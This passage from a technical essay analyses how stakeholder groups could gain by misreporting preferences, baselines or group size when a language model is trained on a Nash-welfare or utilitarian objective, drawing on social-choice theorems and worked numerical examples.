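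The utilitarian rule is strategyproof here. It chooses the response that the most groups like and splits the probability equally among tied responses. Hiding a like can only hurt a response the group wants, and inventing one can only help a response it doesn't want. Groups also can't exaggerate how strongly they like a response, because they don't report intensities, and this removes the main weakness of the utilitarian sum. But a minority whose favourite responses are unpopular gets nothing.

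The Nash rule protects minorities but rewards groups for hiding what they like. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, construct a family of examples, the smallest of which has four parties. Call them groups P, Q, R and S, and suppose they choose between responses W, X, Y and Z:

| Group | Responses it likes | Value, truthful | Value after R hides X |
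|---|---|---|---|
| P | W, Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | W, Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | X, Y, Z | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| S | X | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With truthful reports, the Nash rule gives W and X a probability of 0.5 each. If R claims not to like X, the rule gives each response a probability of 0.25. R still benefits from X, which the trainer has to keep for S, and now also gets Y and Z. Economists call this free-riding, because R relies on S to support a response they both want. In larger versions with n groups, the same lie raises the liar's value from 0.5 to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.95 with 20 groups.

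Under the utilitarian rule, R would lose by this lie. Two groups like each response, so if R is honest, all four responses are equally likely. R likes three of them and gets 0.75. If R hides that it likes X, the rule drops X. R then likes only two of the remaining three and gets about 0.67.

### Excluding groups from what they claim to dislike

Free-riding works because R can still use X after denying that it likes X. For some public goods, an organiser can prevent this. A club can turn people away from meetings they said they couldn't attend, and a cable company can block channels that a household said it didn't want. If a trainer could likewise withhold X from R, R would get only Y and Z after lying, which is worth 0.5, the same as it gets by telling the truth.

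Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that exclusion of this kind makes truthful reporting optimal under the egalitarian rule. It does not do so under the Nash rule, because a group can sometimes gain by claiming to like something it doesn't. Their computer-generated counterexample has four outcomes, a, b, c and d, and 36 parties:

| Outcomes liked | Number of parties |
|---|---|
| a only | 4 |
| b, c and d | 4 |
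| c only | 1 |
| d only | 1 |
| a, b and c | 2 |
| a, b and d | 2 |
| a and c | 7 |
| a and d | 7 |
| b and c | 4 |
| b and d | 4 |

One of the four parties that like only a then claims to like b as well:

| Outcome | Probability, truthful | Probability after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4164 | 0.4180 |
| b | 0.0879 | 0.1390 |
| c | 0.2479 | 0.2215 |
| d | 0.2479 | 0.2216 |

The liar's true value rises from 0.4164 to 0.4180. Exclusion can't prevent this gain, because the liar has not denied liking anything it wants to use.

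The lie works by changing the other parties' weights. It makes b more likely and c and d less likely, so the 14 parties that like a and either c or d are worse off, and their combined weight rises from about 21.1 to 21.9. The eight parties that like b and either c or d are better off, so their weight falls. The liar supports a with less weight than before, because it now appears to be satisfied by b too, but the changes in the other parties' weights slightly more than make up for this.

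The gain is only 0.4% of the value the liar would get by reporting honestly, and the liar would need detailed knowledge of the other 35 parties to find it. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that exclusion would work badly in practice. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin also construct a case by hand with 860 parties, in which the probability of a rises from 0.45 to 0.5 when 44 parties that like only a all claim to like b. If they make the claim one after another, at least one step must raise the probability of a, so the failure doesn't depend on parties acting together.

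### A limit on the gain

Without exclusion, the gains from hiding agreement can be much larger. But Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove that no party can more than double its value by misreporting its preferences under the Nash rule. The bound holds for all concave, non-negative utilities as well as for likes and dislikes, so it applies to ordinary rewards when baselines are zero.

The proof divides each party's value after the lie by its value before. With n parties, these ratios add up to at most n, because otherwise the honest outcome would not have maximised the product of the parties' values. The researchers show that one party's participation can reduce the product of the others' values by at most a factor of e, about 2.72. This limits how much a liar can hurt the others, so their ratios must add up to more than n − 2, and the liar can at most double its own value.

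The researchers also simulated 100 voters choosing between ten options, and generated the voters' likes in three ways. In almost every case, at least one voter could gain by misreporting under the Nash rule. On average, the most successful liar gained between 11% and 18%, compared with more than 70% under the egalitarian rule. Learning the other voters' preferences and computing a good lie might take more effort than such a gain is worth.

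This guarantee means little for a trainer who adds a large constant to every reward, as Zhong and colleagues do, because the bound then applies to the reward plus the constant. In the earlier example with a constant of 3, exaggeration raised group 1's true value from 0.20 to 0.95, but the total including the constant rose only from 3.20 to 3.95, well within the bound.

### Fairness, efficiency and strategyproofness

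A different objective might seem to solve the problem of hidden agreement, but Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong proved in 2005 that no rule for likes and dislikes can have all three of these properties:

- efficiency, which means that no other mixture would make someone better off and nobody worse off;
- strategyproofness;
- an individual fair share, which guarantees each of n parties a value of at least 1/n.

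Aziz, Lederer and Vollen report that Brandl and colleagues strengthened the theorem in 2021. The three properties still conflict when the fair share is replaced with the much weaker requirement that everybody gets more than zero.

The theorem applies directly to training objectives that use only the groups' reports. Letting groups report rewards of any size does not avoid the conflict, because the trainer must still handle groups whose rewards are all 0 or 1. Any objective that gives every group something and never misses a chance to help one group without hurting the others will therefore sometimes reward a lie. The utilitarian rule is efficient and strategyproof for likes and dislikes but can leave a minority with nothing, while the conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof and fair but not always efficient.

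Making the Nash objective slightly more utilitarian doesn't help much either. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen consider every rule that adds up a strictly concave function of the parties' values, which includes the isoelastic objectives with α between 0 and 1, even those that are almost utilitarian. Under any of these rules, a party that lies can, in the worst case, come arbitrarily close to doubling its value. The egalitarian end of the range is no safer without exclusion. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF, a fine-tuning method that maximises the value of the worst-off group, is not strategyproof.

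With richer preferences, even the utilitarian rule becomes open to misreporting. *Funding Public Projects* (2020), which argues for the Nash rule on other grounds, notes that the same is true of every efficient rule except a dictatorship, which follows only one party's wishes.

The conflict is less severe when people receive separate items instead of sharing one outcome. In *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, Aziz and Brown (2020) study a rule that gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money to buy shares of items. If each person values the items at only two levels, nobody can gain by lying under this rule, even as part of a coordinated group. Nash bargaining still lacks this guarantee, even when every item is worth either 1 or 0 to each person.

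The Nash rule does resist misreporting under Leontief preferences. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) considers people who each want a budget divided between projects in particular proportions. If their preferences are Leontief, each person's satisfaction depends entirely on the project furthest short of its ideal share, so extra money for one project cannot make up for a shortage in another. The Nash rule is then fair to coalitions and strategyproof. Groups in the usual model of language-model training do not have such preferences. Their values are averages of rewards, so a good response to one prompt can make up for a bad response to another.

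## Does misstating baseline satisfaction pay?

A group that understates its liking for a compromise looks badly off because its reported value falls. Overstating its baseline has the same effect. In the two-response example, both true baselines are zero. If group 1 claims a baseline of 0.2, the Nash objective becomes (0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2)(1 − p), or 0.8p(1 − p), and p rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Group 1's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A claim of 0.4 raises p to 0.625 and group 1's true value to 0.7. For any claim d1 between 0 and 1, group 1's true value is 0.5 + 0.5 × d1, so it rises by half of any increase in the claim.

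Claiming a baseline of 0.2 has the same effect as reporting that B is worth nothing, because both imply that B leaves group 1 no better off than its baseline. Group 1's reported gain is 0.8p under the first lie and p under the second, and this constant factor doesn't change which policy maximises the product. A baseline claim can also go further than a lie about rewards. If the trainer accepts only rewards of zero or more, group 1 cannot report that B is worth less than 0, but it can claim a baseline of 0.4, which implies that B is worse than having no new model. To get the same policy by lying about rewards, group 1 would have to report B at −1/3.

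Baseline claims don't affect which policy maximises a utilitarian sum, because subtracting a baseline from a group's value lowers the total by the same amount under every policy. But true baselines don't affect the choice either, so the chosen policy can leave a group worse off than it was without the model. Kıbrıs mentions the remedy of considering only outcomes that leave nobody below their baseline. With this restriction, a group gains more by lying than it does under Nash welfare. The unrestricted utilitarian policy always answers B, which is worth 0.2 to group 1. If group 1 claims a baseline of 0.4, the trainer has to raise p to 0.25, which gives group 1 exactly 0.4. Above 0.2, any increase in group 1's claim raises the value it receives by the same amount, compared with half that amount under Nash welfare.

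The trainer can't check a group's claim about its baseline satisfaction against comparison data, which show only the differences between rewards. Annotators would have to compare responses with the baseline itself. They can do this if the baseline is another model's answers, but not if it is, say, the usefulness of a department's existing software. The trainer could offer "no model" as an option in the comparisons, but a strategic group could tell its annotators to choose it even when they prefer a response.

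*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the baseline as a fallback that designers must specify but usually leave implicit. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares the Nash product with a utilitarian sum, does not treat specifying the baseline as a significant assumption, because the utilities can be stipulated. That is reasonable when a researcher writes down the utilities, but a trainer who asks groups for their baselines gives each group a reason to misstate its own.

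### How far claims rise

Suppose two groups want opposite things. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, and group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1, so their values are p and 1 − p. If they claim baselines of d1 and d2, the trainer maximises (p − d1)(1 − p − d2). The slope of this product is (1 − p − d2) − (p − d1), which reaches zero at

p = (1 + d1 − d2)/2.

Each group gets the amount it claims plus half of what the two claims leave over. Raising a claim by 0.1 therefore gains a group 0.05, whatever the other group has claimed. If both start at zero, p is 0.5. If group 1 then claims 0.4, p rises to 0.7. Group 2 can respond by claiming 0.6, lowering p to 0.4. The claims now add up to 1, so each group gets exactly what it claimed. If either group claims any more, no policy can satisfy both.

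When the exponents are unequal, small groups have the most to gain from overstating their baselines. If the exponents w1 and w2 add up to 1, group 1 gets a share w1 of the remainder, so it keeps 1 − w1 of anything it adds to its claim. If each exponent is the group's share of the members, a group with 10% of the members keeps nine tenths of what it adds, and a group with 90% keeps one tenth.

This escalation resembles Nash's 1953 demand game, in which two players simultaneously demand payoffs. If the demands are jointly feasible, both players get what they demanded, and otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. Anbarci, Rong and Roy, in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, point out that every efficient division is an equilibrium, so the game doesn't predict which one the players will reach. There is also a "chilling" equilibrium, in which both players demand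 the most they could get and receive their disagreement payoffs. Baseline claims work the same way if the groups get no new model when their claims are incompatible. Group 1's best reply is 0.4 when group 2 claims 0.6, and 0.1 when group 2 claims 0.9. If both claim 1, neither gains by lowering its claim alone, because group 1 could then satisfy group 2's claim only by accepting p = 0.

Players in Nash's game lose whatever neither of them demands, whereas a Nash welfare trainer shares it out. Anbarci and colleagues describe a 1991 variant by Carlsson in which players sometimes make mistakes and the game also shares out some of the remainder. The player entitled to the larger share of the remainder gets the lower payoff. This fits the calculation above, in which the group with the larger share has less reason to raise its claim.

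Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making the players slightly unsure which demands were feasible. Demanding more then raises the risk of failure, and as the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution measured from the true disagreement payoffs. Groups might similarly restrain their claims if they believed the trainer would abandon the project when claims were incompatible.

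The trainer therefore needs a policy for incompatible claims. The sum of logarithms is undefined when a gain is negative, so training would visibly fail. With the product, the problem is easier to miss. If two groups both claim 0.6, p = 0.5 gives each a gain of −0.1, and the product is positive. The formula for p still holds, so a trainer who didn't check the signs would go on rewarding higher claims. If the trainer responded to incompatible claims by choosing p = 0.5, each group could secure at least 0.5 by claiming 1. Anbarci and colleagues report a similar problem in labour disputes, where arbitrators who split the difference make both sides reluctant to concede beforehand.

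### Ways to set the baseline

A trainer has several alternatives to believing whatever baseline a group reports. In the two-response example, they lead to different policies even when everyone is honest:

| Baseline | p, truthful | A lie that can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.375 | Understating B |
| A fixed constant of −1 | 0.25 | Exaggerating every reward |
| Each group's worst response | 0.5 | Hiding a strong dislike |
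| Reported outside option, truly worth 0 | 0.375 | Claiming a better option |
| Initial model that mixes A and B equally | 0.5 | Understating a compromise |

The lies about a strong dislike and a compromise require at least three responses.

Zero is a sensible baseline only if the reward scale has a natural zero, and rewards fitted to comparisons don't have one. A fixed constant has the same problem, and it also lets people gain by exaggerating, as the constant C0 did.

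Using each group's worst response as the baseline avoids the need for a natural zero but penalises groups that strongly dislike something. Suppose group 1 values a third response, D, at −1 and group 2 values it at 0. D is worse than B for both groups, so the trainer will never choose it. Yet it lowers group 1's baseline to −1, which makes group 1 look well off whatever the model does, so the trainer makes the model always answer B and group 1 gets 0.2. Group 1 can safely pretend that D is no worse than B, because the model won't produce D whether or not group 1 lies. Its baseline then rises to 0.2, p rises to 0.5 and its true value rises to 0.6.

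A group's outside option is what it would have if it didn't take part, such as a smaller model of its own. This is the closest equivalent to the disagreement point in bargaining theory, but often only the group knows its value. Changing the bargaining rule doesn't remove the incentive to overstate that value. Thomson showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) that the best-known rules all give a party more when its disagreement payoff rises and the others' stay the same.

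A group can also change the outside options instead of lying about them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to agents who can't negotiate, discusses Nash's "threat point", where players strengthen their bargaining positions by choosing what they would do without an agreement. It shows that this can produce outcomes worse than a Nash equilibrium. A strategyproof rule does not prevent this, because a group that carries out such a plan can report its baseline truthfully.

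### Measuring gains from the initial model

The trainer can instead use the initial model as the baseline and compute each group's satisfaction with it from the group's reported rewards, so no group has to report a baseline separately. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes its satisfaction with the initial and trained models equally, so its gain stays the same. Multiplying them all by a positive constant still doesn't change which model maximises Nash welfare. The trainer therefore needs only the relative sizes of the gaps between a group's rewards, which comparisons can provide.

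*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also uses a baseline of this kind, measuring each person's welfare relative to what they would get if the model chose randomly between two options. In multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks at once, the baseline can be the model before its next update (*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, 2025).

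Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat groups that share a predictive model as bargainers, with a simple predictor such as the average outcome as their disagreement point. They measure each group's improvement over this baseline as a share of what it could gain from a model of its own, and their rule maximises the smallest share. They tested the rule by predicting the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages, and each group got 57% of its possible improvement. A standard method that ignores the baseline gave non-white workers 82% and white workers −74%, so its predictions for white workers were worse than the simple average. Han and colleagues computed these figures from recorded incomes, so the groups had nothing to misreport.

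A baseline set by the initial model favours the status quo. In the two-response example, any change in p helps one group and hurts the other, so the trainer must leave p where it started, whether that was 0.5 or 0.05. Training can help both groups only if there is a compromise response, or if the groups care about different prompts and each can concede on those it cares less about.

When a compromise response exists, a group can still gain by understating how much it likes that response. Suppose responses A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and 0.7 to group 1 and 0, 1 and 0.7 to group 2. The initial model produces A and B equally often, so each group's baseline is 0.5. If both groups report honestly, the trained model always produces C, and each group gains 0.2 over its baseline.

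Now suppose group 1 reports C at 0.55. The initial model never produces C, so group 1's baseline stays at 0.5 and its reported gain from C drops to 0.05. If the trainer moves a probability q from C to A, the objective is (0.05 + 0.45q)(0.2 − 0.7q), which is highest when q is about 0.09. Group 1's true value rises from 0.70 to about 0.73, and group 2's falls from 0.70 to about 0.64. To misreport C this way, group 1's annotators only have to pick A over C in 61% of comparisons instead of 57%, and C over B in 63% instead of 67%.

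With baselines of zero, the same lie would have achieved nothing, because group 1 would have to report C below 0.5 to change the policy. The higher baseline makes the true gains smaller, so a lie of a given size changes them by a larger proportion. Reporting C at 0.55 raises group 1's weight from 5 to 20 when gains are measured from the initial model, but only from about 1.4 to 1.8 when they are measured from zero.

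Group 1 can also raise its baseline indirectly by pretending to like B. If it reports a satisfaction of 0.3 with B instead of 0, the initial model appears to give the group 0.65, and the trainer moves about 6% of the probability from C to A.

Group 1 would gain more from a bigger lie about C. As its report falls towards 0.3, its true value rises to about 0.79 and group 2's falls to 0.5. Below 0.3, no change appears to help both groups, so the trainer keeps the initial model. As long as group 2 reports honestly, it never falls below its baseline, but it can lose almost all of the gain it would have made over that baseline.

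### Claiming that every change does harm

Kıbrıs notes that in Nash's bargaining model, an agreement requires everyone's consent, so any party can cause disagreement by refusing. A trainer who promises to leave no group below its baseline gives each group the same veto. A group that reports its own baseline can set it higher than the value of even its favourite response, so that every change appears to harm it. The trainer must then keep the initial model or break the promise.

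If the trainer computes the baseline from reported rewards, a group cannot claim that the initial model is better for it than every response, because its value for the initial model is an average of its rewards and at least one response must be as good as that average. But the group can still block any change by reporting that it dislikes everything the other groups would accept, as group 1 does when it reports a reward below 0.3 for C.

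A veto often hurts the group that uses it. Group 1 would get 0.5 by blocking C, compared with 0.7 if it told the truth. A veto helps a group only if the group prefers the initial model to what training would otherwise produce. In the two-response example with baselines of zero, an initial model that mixes A and B equally gives group 1 a value of 0.6, while the Nash policy gives it 0.5, so group 1 would use a veto. With more groups, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from a veto, and one veto is enough to stop the training.

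*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested vetoes in games where language models represented three groups. One representative, the proposer, chose a plan to put to a vote. Under the unanimity rule, a single "no" returned every group to its fallback payoff. In one game the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative vetoed it, since 33 was less than its group's fallback of 42. Across 120 offers by the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the voters passed all 37 that helped everyone, and the representative of the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83.

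In other games with GPT-4.1, where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense. Only two of 24 passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. The veto protected the groups, but most opportunities for mutual gain went unused because the proposers seldom offered them. A Nash welfare trainer searches over all policies and would find such opportunities if the reports were honest. Ali's games don't test whether representatives would report honestly, because the payoffs were public and no representative could falsely claim a better fallback.

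### When only the group knows its baseline

Economists have studied whether any rule can take private baselines into account and still give the parties a reason to report them truthfully. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, consider two parties who both know that some deal would benefit them both, and who know everything about each other except what each would get without a deal (its disagreement payoff). If the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line, as they do for two wholly opposed groups, and every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible, a truthful rule that always reaches an efficient deal must ignore those payoffs, so a party's expected result cannot depend on its own disagreement payoff.

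The reason is simplest when one party's disagreement payoff reveals nothing about the other's. If the parties always reach a deal, neither ever receives its disagreement payoff, so it doesn't affect which deal a party wants. If claiming a high payoff led to better terms, every party would claim one. The argument also holds when there are more than two parties and when the efficient outcomes don't lie on a straight line.

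Van Damme and Lang illustrate the result with two people who must decide which of them gets a dollar. If they can't agree, each gets 25 cents. When their risk attitudes are known, standard bargaining rules give the more risk-averse person a better chance of winning the dollar. When their risk attitudes are private, but both are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, any rule that is truthful, efficient and symmetric must toss a fair coin.

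For the two opposed groups, the equivalent is to fix p at 0.5 and not ask about baselines. This works if neither group's outside option could be worth more than 0.5. If group 1's option might be worth 0.6, group 1 may refuse to take part, even when a different p would have suited both groups.

Rules meant to equalise the parties' gains do much worse. If the parties can pay each other and their disagreement payoffs are private and independent, a truthful rule that gives both the same expected gain must result in disagreement in almost every case. The only possible exception is when both parties' disagreement payoffs are as low as they could be.

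A compromise response can create exceptions to the main result. Van Damme and Lang construct a case with a compromise worth 0.7 to both parties, like C above, in which parties with a strong alternative expect about 0.75 and parties with a weak one about 0.58. The two alternatives must be almost perfectly negatively correlated, so that a strong party nearly always faces a weak one. A weak party that pretended to be strong would then nearly always face a genuinely strong one, and the rule would pick one party's favourite outcome at random, which is worth only about 0.5 on average. A trainer would rarely know enough about the groups' beliefs to design such a rule.

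Truthful reporting is easier to achieve if the trainer will accept occasional failure. Suppose the two groups are wholly opposed and group 1's outside option is worth either 0 or 0.4, but only group 1 knows which. The trainer lets group 1 choose between p = 0.5 for certain and p = 0.6 with a 20% chance that the trainer cancels the project. If the outside option is worth 0, the second offer is worth 0.48 to group 1, so it takes the first. If the outside option is worth 0.4, the second offer is worth 0.56, so it takes the second. Group 1's choice reveals its baseline, but when its outside option is worth 0.4, the trainer cancels one project in five. Van Damme and Lang doubt that such a rule would survive if the parties could renegotiate, because after a cancellation both would still prefer a deal to none.

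## Do groups gain by coordinating, splitting or inflating their size?

A group that reports its rewards and baseline honestly can still gain by registering as several groups. Suppose group 1 wants only A, group 2 wants only B, and each has a weight of 1. If p is the probability of A, the Nash objective is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. If group 1 registers as two groups with the same preferences, the objective becomes p²(1 − p) and p rises to 2/3. With k registrations, p is k/(k + 1), so each extra registration raises p by less than the one before.

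Under a utilitarian sum, two registrations are enough to control the policy. Even if the trainer rescales every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, the total is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the model always answers A unless the KL penalty is strong. If the initial model answers A and B equally often, p is still above 0.999 with a penalty of 0.1, but falls to 0.73 with a penalty of 1.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the same sensitivity in ordinary RLHF without a penalty, where a group with barely more than half the annotators gets its favourite response every time. With 500 annotators on each side, one fake annotator would decide the policy. If a Nash trainer weighted each side by its number of annotators, the fake annotator would move p only from 0.5 to about 0.5005.

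### Merging and Harsanyi's paradox

If groups gain by splitting, they should lose by merging. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that a person can do worse bargaining in a coalition than alone. When three people divide a dollar by Nash's rule, each gets a third. If two of them form a coalition that counts as one bargainer, the coalition gets half, so each member's share drops to a quarter. Similarly, if two hospitals want A and a third wants B, p is 2/3 when the two register separately and 1/2 when they register as one.

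In *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) study the formula behind this result. It raises each person's gain to the power of one divided by the size of their coalition, so the exponents in every coalition add up to 1. They prove that five solutions from the wider theory of coalitions all reduce to this formula in bargaining problems, so the paradox arises under all five.

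Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, find that joining a group hurts its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains unless everyone agrees, but can help them in other settings. They attribute the loss, known as the Harsanyi paradox, to "rights to talk", because people who merge exchange several such rights for one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, proposes a procedure that makes larger coalitions proportionally more likely to make the final offer. In one three-player example, two players can each expect 1.135 on their own, but if they merge they each get 1.125 under a standard rule and 1.167 under the new procedure. Vidal-Puga (2012) proves that weighting coalitions by size removes the paradox in all convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a small one.

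Another reply is that the paradox matters little when nobody can leave their coalition. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, give the example of countries negotiating over greenhouse gas emissions, with each country treated as a coalition of local governments. The situation is similar when a developer draws the boundaries between groups instead of letting them register themselves.

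### Weighting groups by size

If each group's size is used as its exponent, a group gains nothing by splitting. If 50 like-minded people divide into two groups of 25, they contribute p²⁵ × p²⁵, which is still p⁵⁰.

Splitting or merging leaves a side's total bargaining power unchanged only if each group's exponent in the Nash product is exactly proportional to its size. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterise a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant α. Suppose α is 1/2 and two opposed groups have 100 members each, so each has a bargaining power of 10. If one splits into four groups of 25, each has a bargaining power of 5, and the total of 20 raises that side's share from 1/2 to 2/3. When α is above 1, groups gain by merging instead.

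Even with proportional weights, merging is risky for groups that want different things. Suppose three groups of equal size want A, B and C. If they report separately, each gets a 1/3 share. If the first two submit one averaged reward, their combined share stays at 2/3, but training no longer favours dividing it between A and B, so one of the two groups could get nothing.

Size weights also reward groups for overstating their size. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) proved that weighted Nash solutions are exactly those that arise when the parties in an unweighted problem are replicated. Claiming twice as many members is therefore equivalent to registering twice. In the two-response example, group 1 raises its true value from 0.5 to 0.667 by doing this, and lowers group 2's from 0.625 to 0.417. Scale invariance does not prevent this, because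 size enters as an exponent, not a multiplier. Under a utilitarian sum, a false size acts as a multiplier on rewards, but normalising the rewards does not remove it.

Sun and colleagues assume a publicly known maximum group size, and their experiments confirm that groups gain by overstating their size when reporting is free. Under a maximum, small groups can exaggerate the most, and a group that has reached the maximum can register a second time.

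A group can also grow by recruiting real people who don't care about the outcome. Vidal-Puga considers two players who can share a dollar if they agree, where one of them joins with a third player who contributes nothing. Under the size-weighted procedure, the enlarged side gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. Vidal-Puga defends this kind of result, arguing that such a player may still have bargaining power. In training, indifferent people would have no effect if they registered as their own group, since every policy gives them the same value, but they raise group 1's exponent if they join it.

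### Pooling data honestly

Groups can coordinate without lying, for example when two sets of groups combine their data. If the Nash rule would choose the same policy for each set alone, it also chooses that policy for the combined data. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* notes that this holds for all non-negative utilities.

When the two policies differ, pooling can have surprising effects. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) reports that an option can get nothing in two separate elections and a significant share when they are combined. The following preferences, constructed to match the shares in its example, show how:

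| Responses liked | Voters in first election | Voters in second election |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 50 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 200 |
| B and C | 48 | 0 |
| C only | 1 | 1 |

In the first election, A gets 50/99 and C gets 49/99. In the second, A gets 201/202 and C gets 1/202. B gets nothing in either, because slightly more people like C in the first and A in the second. In the combined election, B is the only response that appeals to both large blocs, and it gets about 0.475. A sudden change in the policy after groups pool their data is therefore not evidence of manipulation.

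### Agreeing on a joint misreport

Groups can also agree on what to lie about. Suppose four groups have equal weight, two wanting A and two wanting B, and the earlier compromise C is worth 0.6 to each of them. If all four are honest, the trainer always produces C and each group gets 0.6.

If only one of the two groups that prefer A reports C at 0.45, the policy doesn't change. If both do, the policy produces A about 9% of the time, and each group's true value rises to 0.636. A group acting alone must report C below about 0.43 to change the policy, whereas two acting together only have to go below 0.5. Larger lies also work better when both groups tell them. If one group reports 0.41, the probability of A rises to about 2%, but if both do, it rises to 15% and each group's true value rises to 0.66.

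Neither partner has a reason to back out of this agreement. If one reports 0.41, the other gets 0.61 by being honest and 0.66 by lying too.

When a model is trained to maximise the sum of utilities, groups can gain by colluding even where no group can gain by lying alone, as when groups report only likes and dislikes. Suppose group 1 likes only A, group 2 likes only B, and two other groups like only C. C wins, and groups 1 and 2 get nothing. If groups 1 and 2 both claim to like A and B, all three responses tie with two supporters each. With the tie split evenly, groups 1 and 2 each get a utility of 1/3.

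That pact is fragile, however. If group 1 breaks it and reports only A, then A ties with C, group 1 gets 1/2 and group 2 gets nothing. Under the Nash rule, these partners have no reason to make the pact, because each gets 1/4 whether they report honestly or trade support.

### Guarantees for coalitions

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that, when parties report only likes and dislikes, the Nash rule protects coalitions in several ways:

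- Strict participation: a party that takes part does better than if it had stayed away, unless it would have got the maximum value of 1 anyway.
- Average fair share: if s of the n parties all like some response, their average value is at least s/n.
- Core fair share: no coalition of s parties could make one member better off, and none worse off, by taking control of a share s/n of the probability and giving up the rest.

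A policy can satisfy average fair share but fail core fair share. Suppose party 1 likes A, party 2 likes A and B, party 3 likes B and party 4 likes C. A policy with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 for A, B and C satisfies average fair share and gives the first three parties 0.35, 0.70 and 0.35. It fails core fair share because those three parties, if they controlled three quarters of the probability, could split it equally between A and B and get 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375. The Nash rule gives them these higher values.

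The weaker claim, that a group never loses by taking part, has a short proof that holds for any non-negative utilities. Without group 1, the trainer chooses the policy that maximises the product of the other groups' values. If group 1 joined and the trainer switched to a policy that was worse for group 1, the old policy would have given group 1 strictly more and the other groups at least as high a product. The trainer would therefore have kept the old policy.

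These guarantees concern how much influence a coalition has, not whether its members report truthfully. Strict participation compares an honest report with no report, so it doesn't cover false reports. In the earlier free-riding example, R gained at S's expense by hiding that it liked X, yet S still had the quarter that fair share guarantees to one party in four. *Funding Public Projects* argues for the Nash rule because the rule encourages people to contribute money, but the paper explicitly sets misreporting aside because its main objective is efficiency.

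Strict participation also lets a group benefit from inventing members, because a like-minded newcomer always helps a party that does not yet have everything it wants. Ten people out of 100 who all like the same response have a guaranteed average of 10%. If they add 80 fictitious members, they appear to be 90 people out of 180, and the guarantee rises to 50%. This tactic fails under the egalitarian rule, where adding exact copies does not change the outcome, but a large honest group then counts no more than one person with the same preferences.

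Duplicating a group's comparisons has a different effect from duplicating the group itself. If the trainer fits one reward per group and sets the weights separately, duplicating all of a group's comparisons changes neither its fitted reward nor its weight, and only makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. If the trainer pools the comparisons, or infers each group's size from how much data it supplies, every duplicate counts as extra support.

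### Why group strategyproofness conflicts with efficiency

A rule is group strategyproof if coalitions can't gain by misreporting. The strong version rules out any joint lie that helps at least one member and hurts none. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) defines the weak version, which rules out only lies from which every member strictly gains. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin note that group versions of strategyproofness are incompatible with efficiency when parties report likes and dislikes about a shared outcome.

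A worked argument with three groups shows why the strong version fails, assuming that the rule treats all groups and all responses alike:

1. Suppose group 1 likes A and B, group 2 likes only A, and group 3 likes only B. Group 1 gets 1 under any mixture of A and B, so it could do group 2 a favour by reporting only A, or group 3 a favour by reporting only B. The rule must make both favours useless. When two groups want one response and the third wants another, the majority's response can therefore get at most 1/2.
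2. If the three groups like only A, only B and only C respectively, each response gets 1/3.
3. Suppose group 1 likes A and B, group 2 likes only B, and group 3 likes only C. An efficient rule never chooses A, because B satisfies group 1 equally well and also satisfies group 2. But group 1 could claim to like only A, and A and B would then get 2/3 between them. To discourage this, the rule must give B at least 2/3 when group 1 is honest.
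4. Now suppose groups 1 and 2 both like only B, and group 3 likes only C. By the first step, B gets at most 1/2. If group 1 claims to like A as well, the third step gives B at least 2/3, so group 1 gains by lying.

The weak version is easier to achieve when people receive separate items, and *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* describes an allocation method that satisfies it. When people share a single policy, the utilitarian rule fails even the weak version, as the pact over A and B shows.

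### What a developer must verify

If every registered group has the same weight, the developer must check that each represents a separate interest. The developer can't judge this by whether reports match, because two real departments may honestly want the same thing. If weights are proportional to size, like-minded people gain nothing by splitting or merging, so the developer can concentrate on counting distinct people. The count should come from a source that the group doesn't control, and the developer must decide in advance who qualifies, or groups will enrol people with no stake in the model. Tying a group's weight to the money it contributes would make fictitious members useless, but it would also give richer groups more influence.

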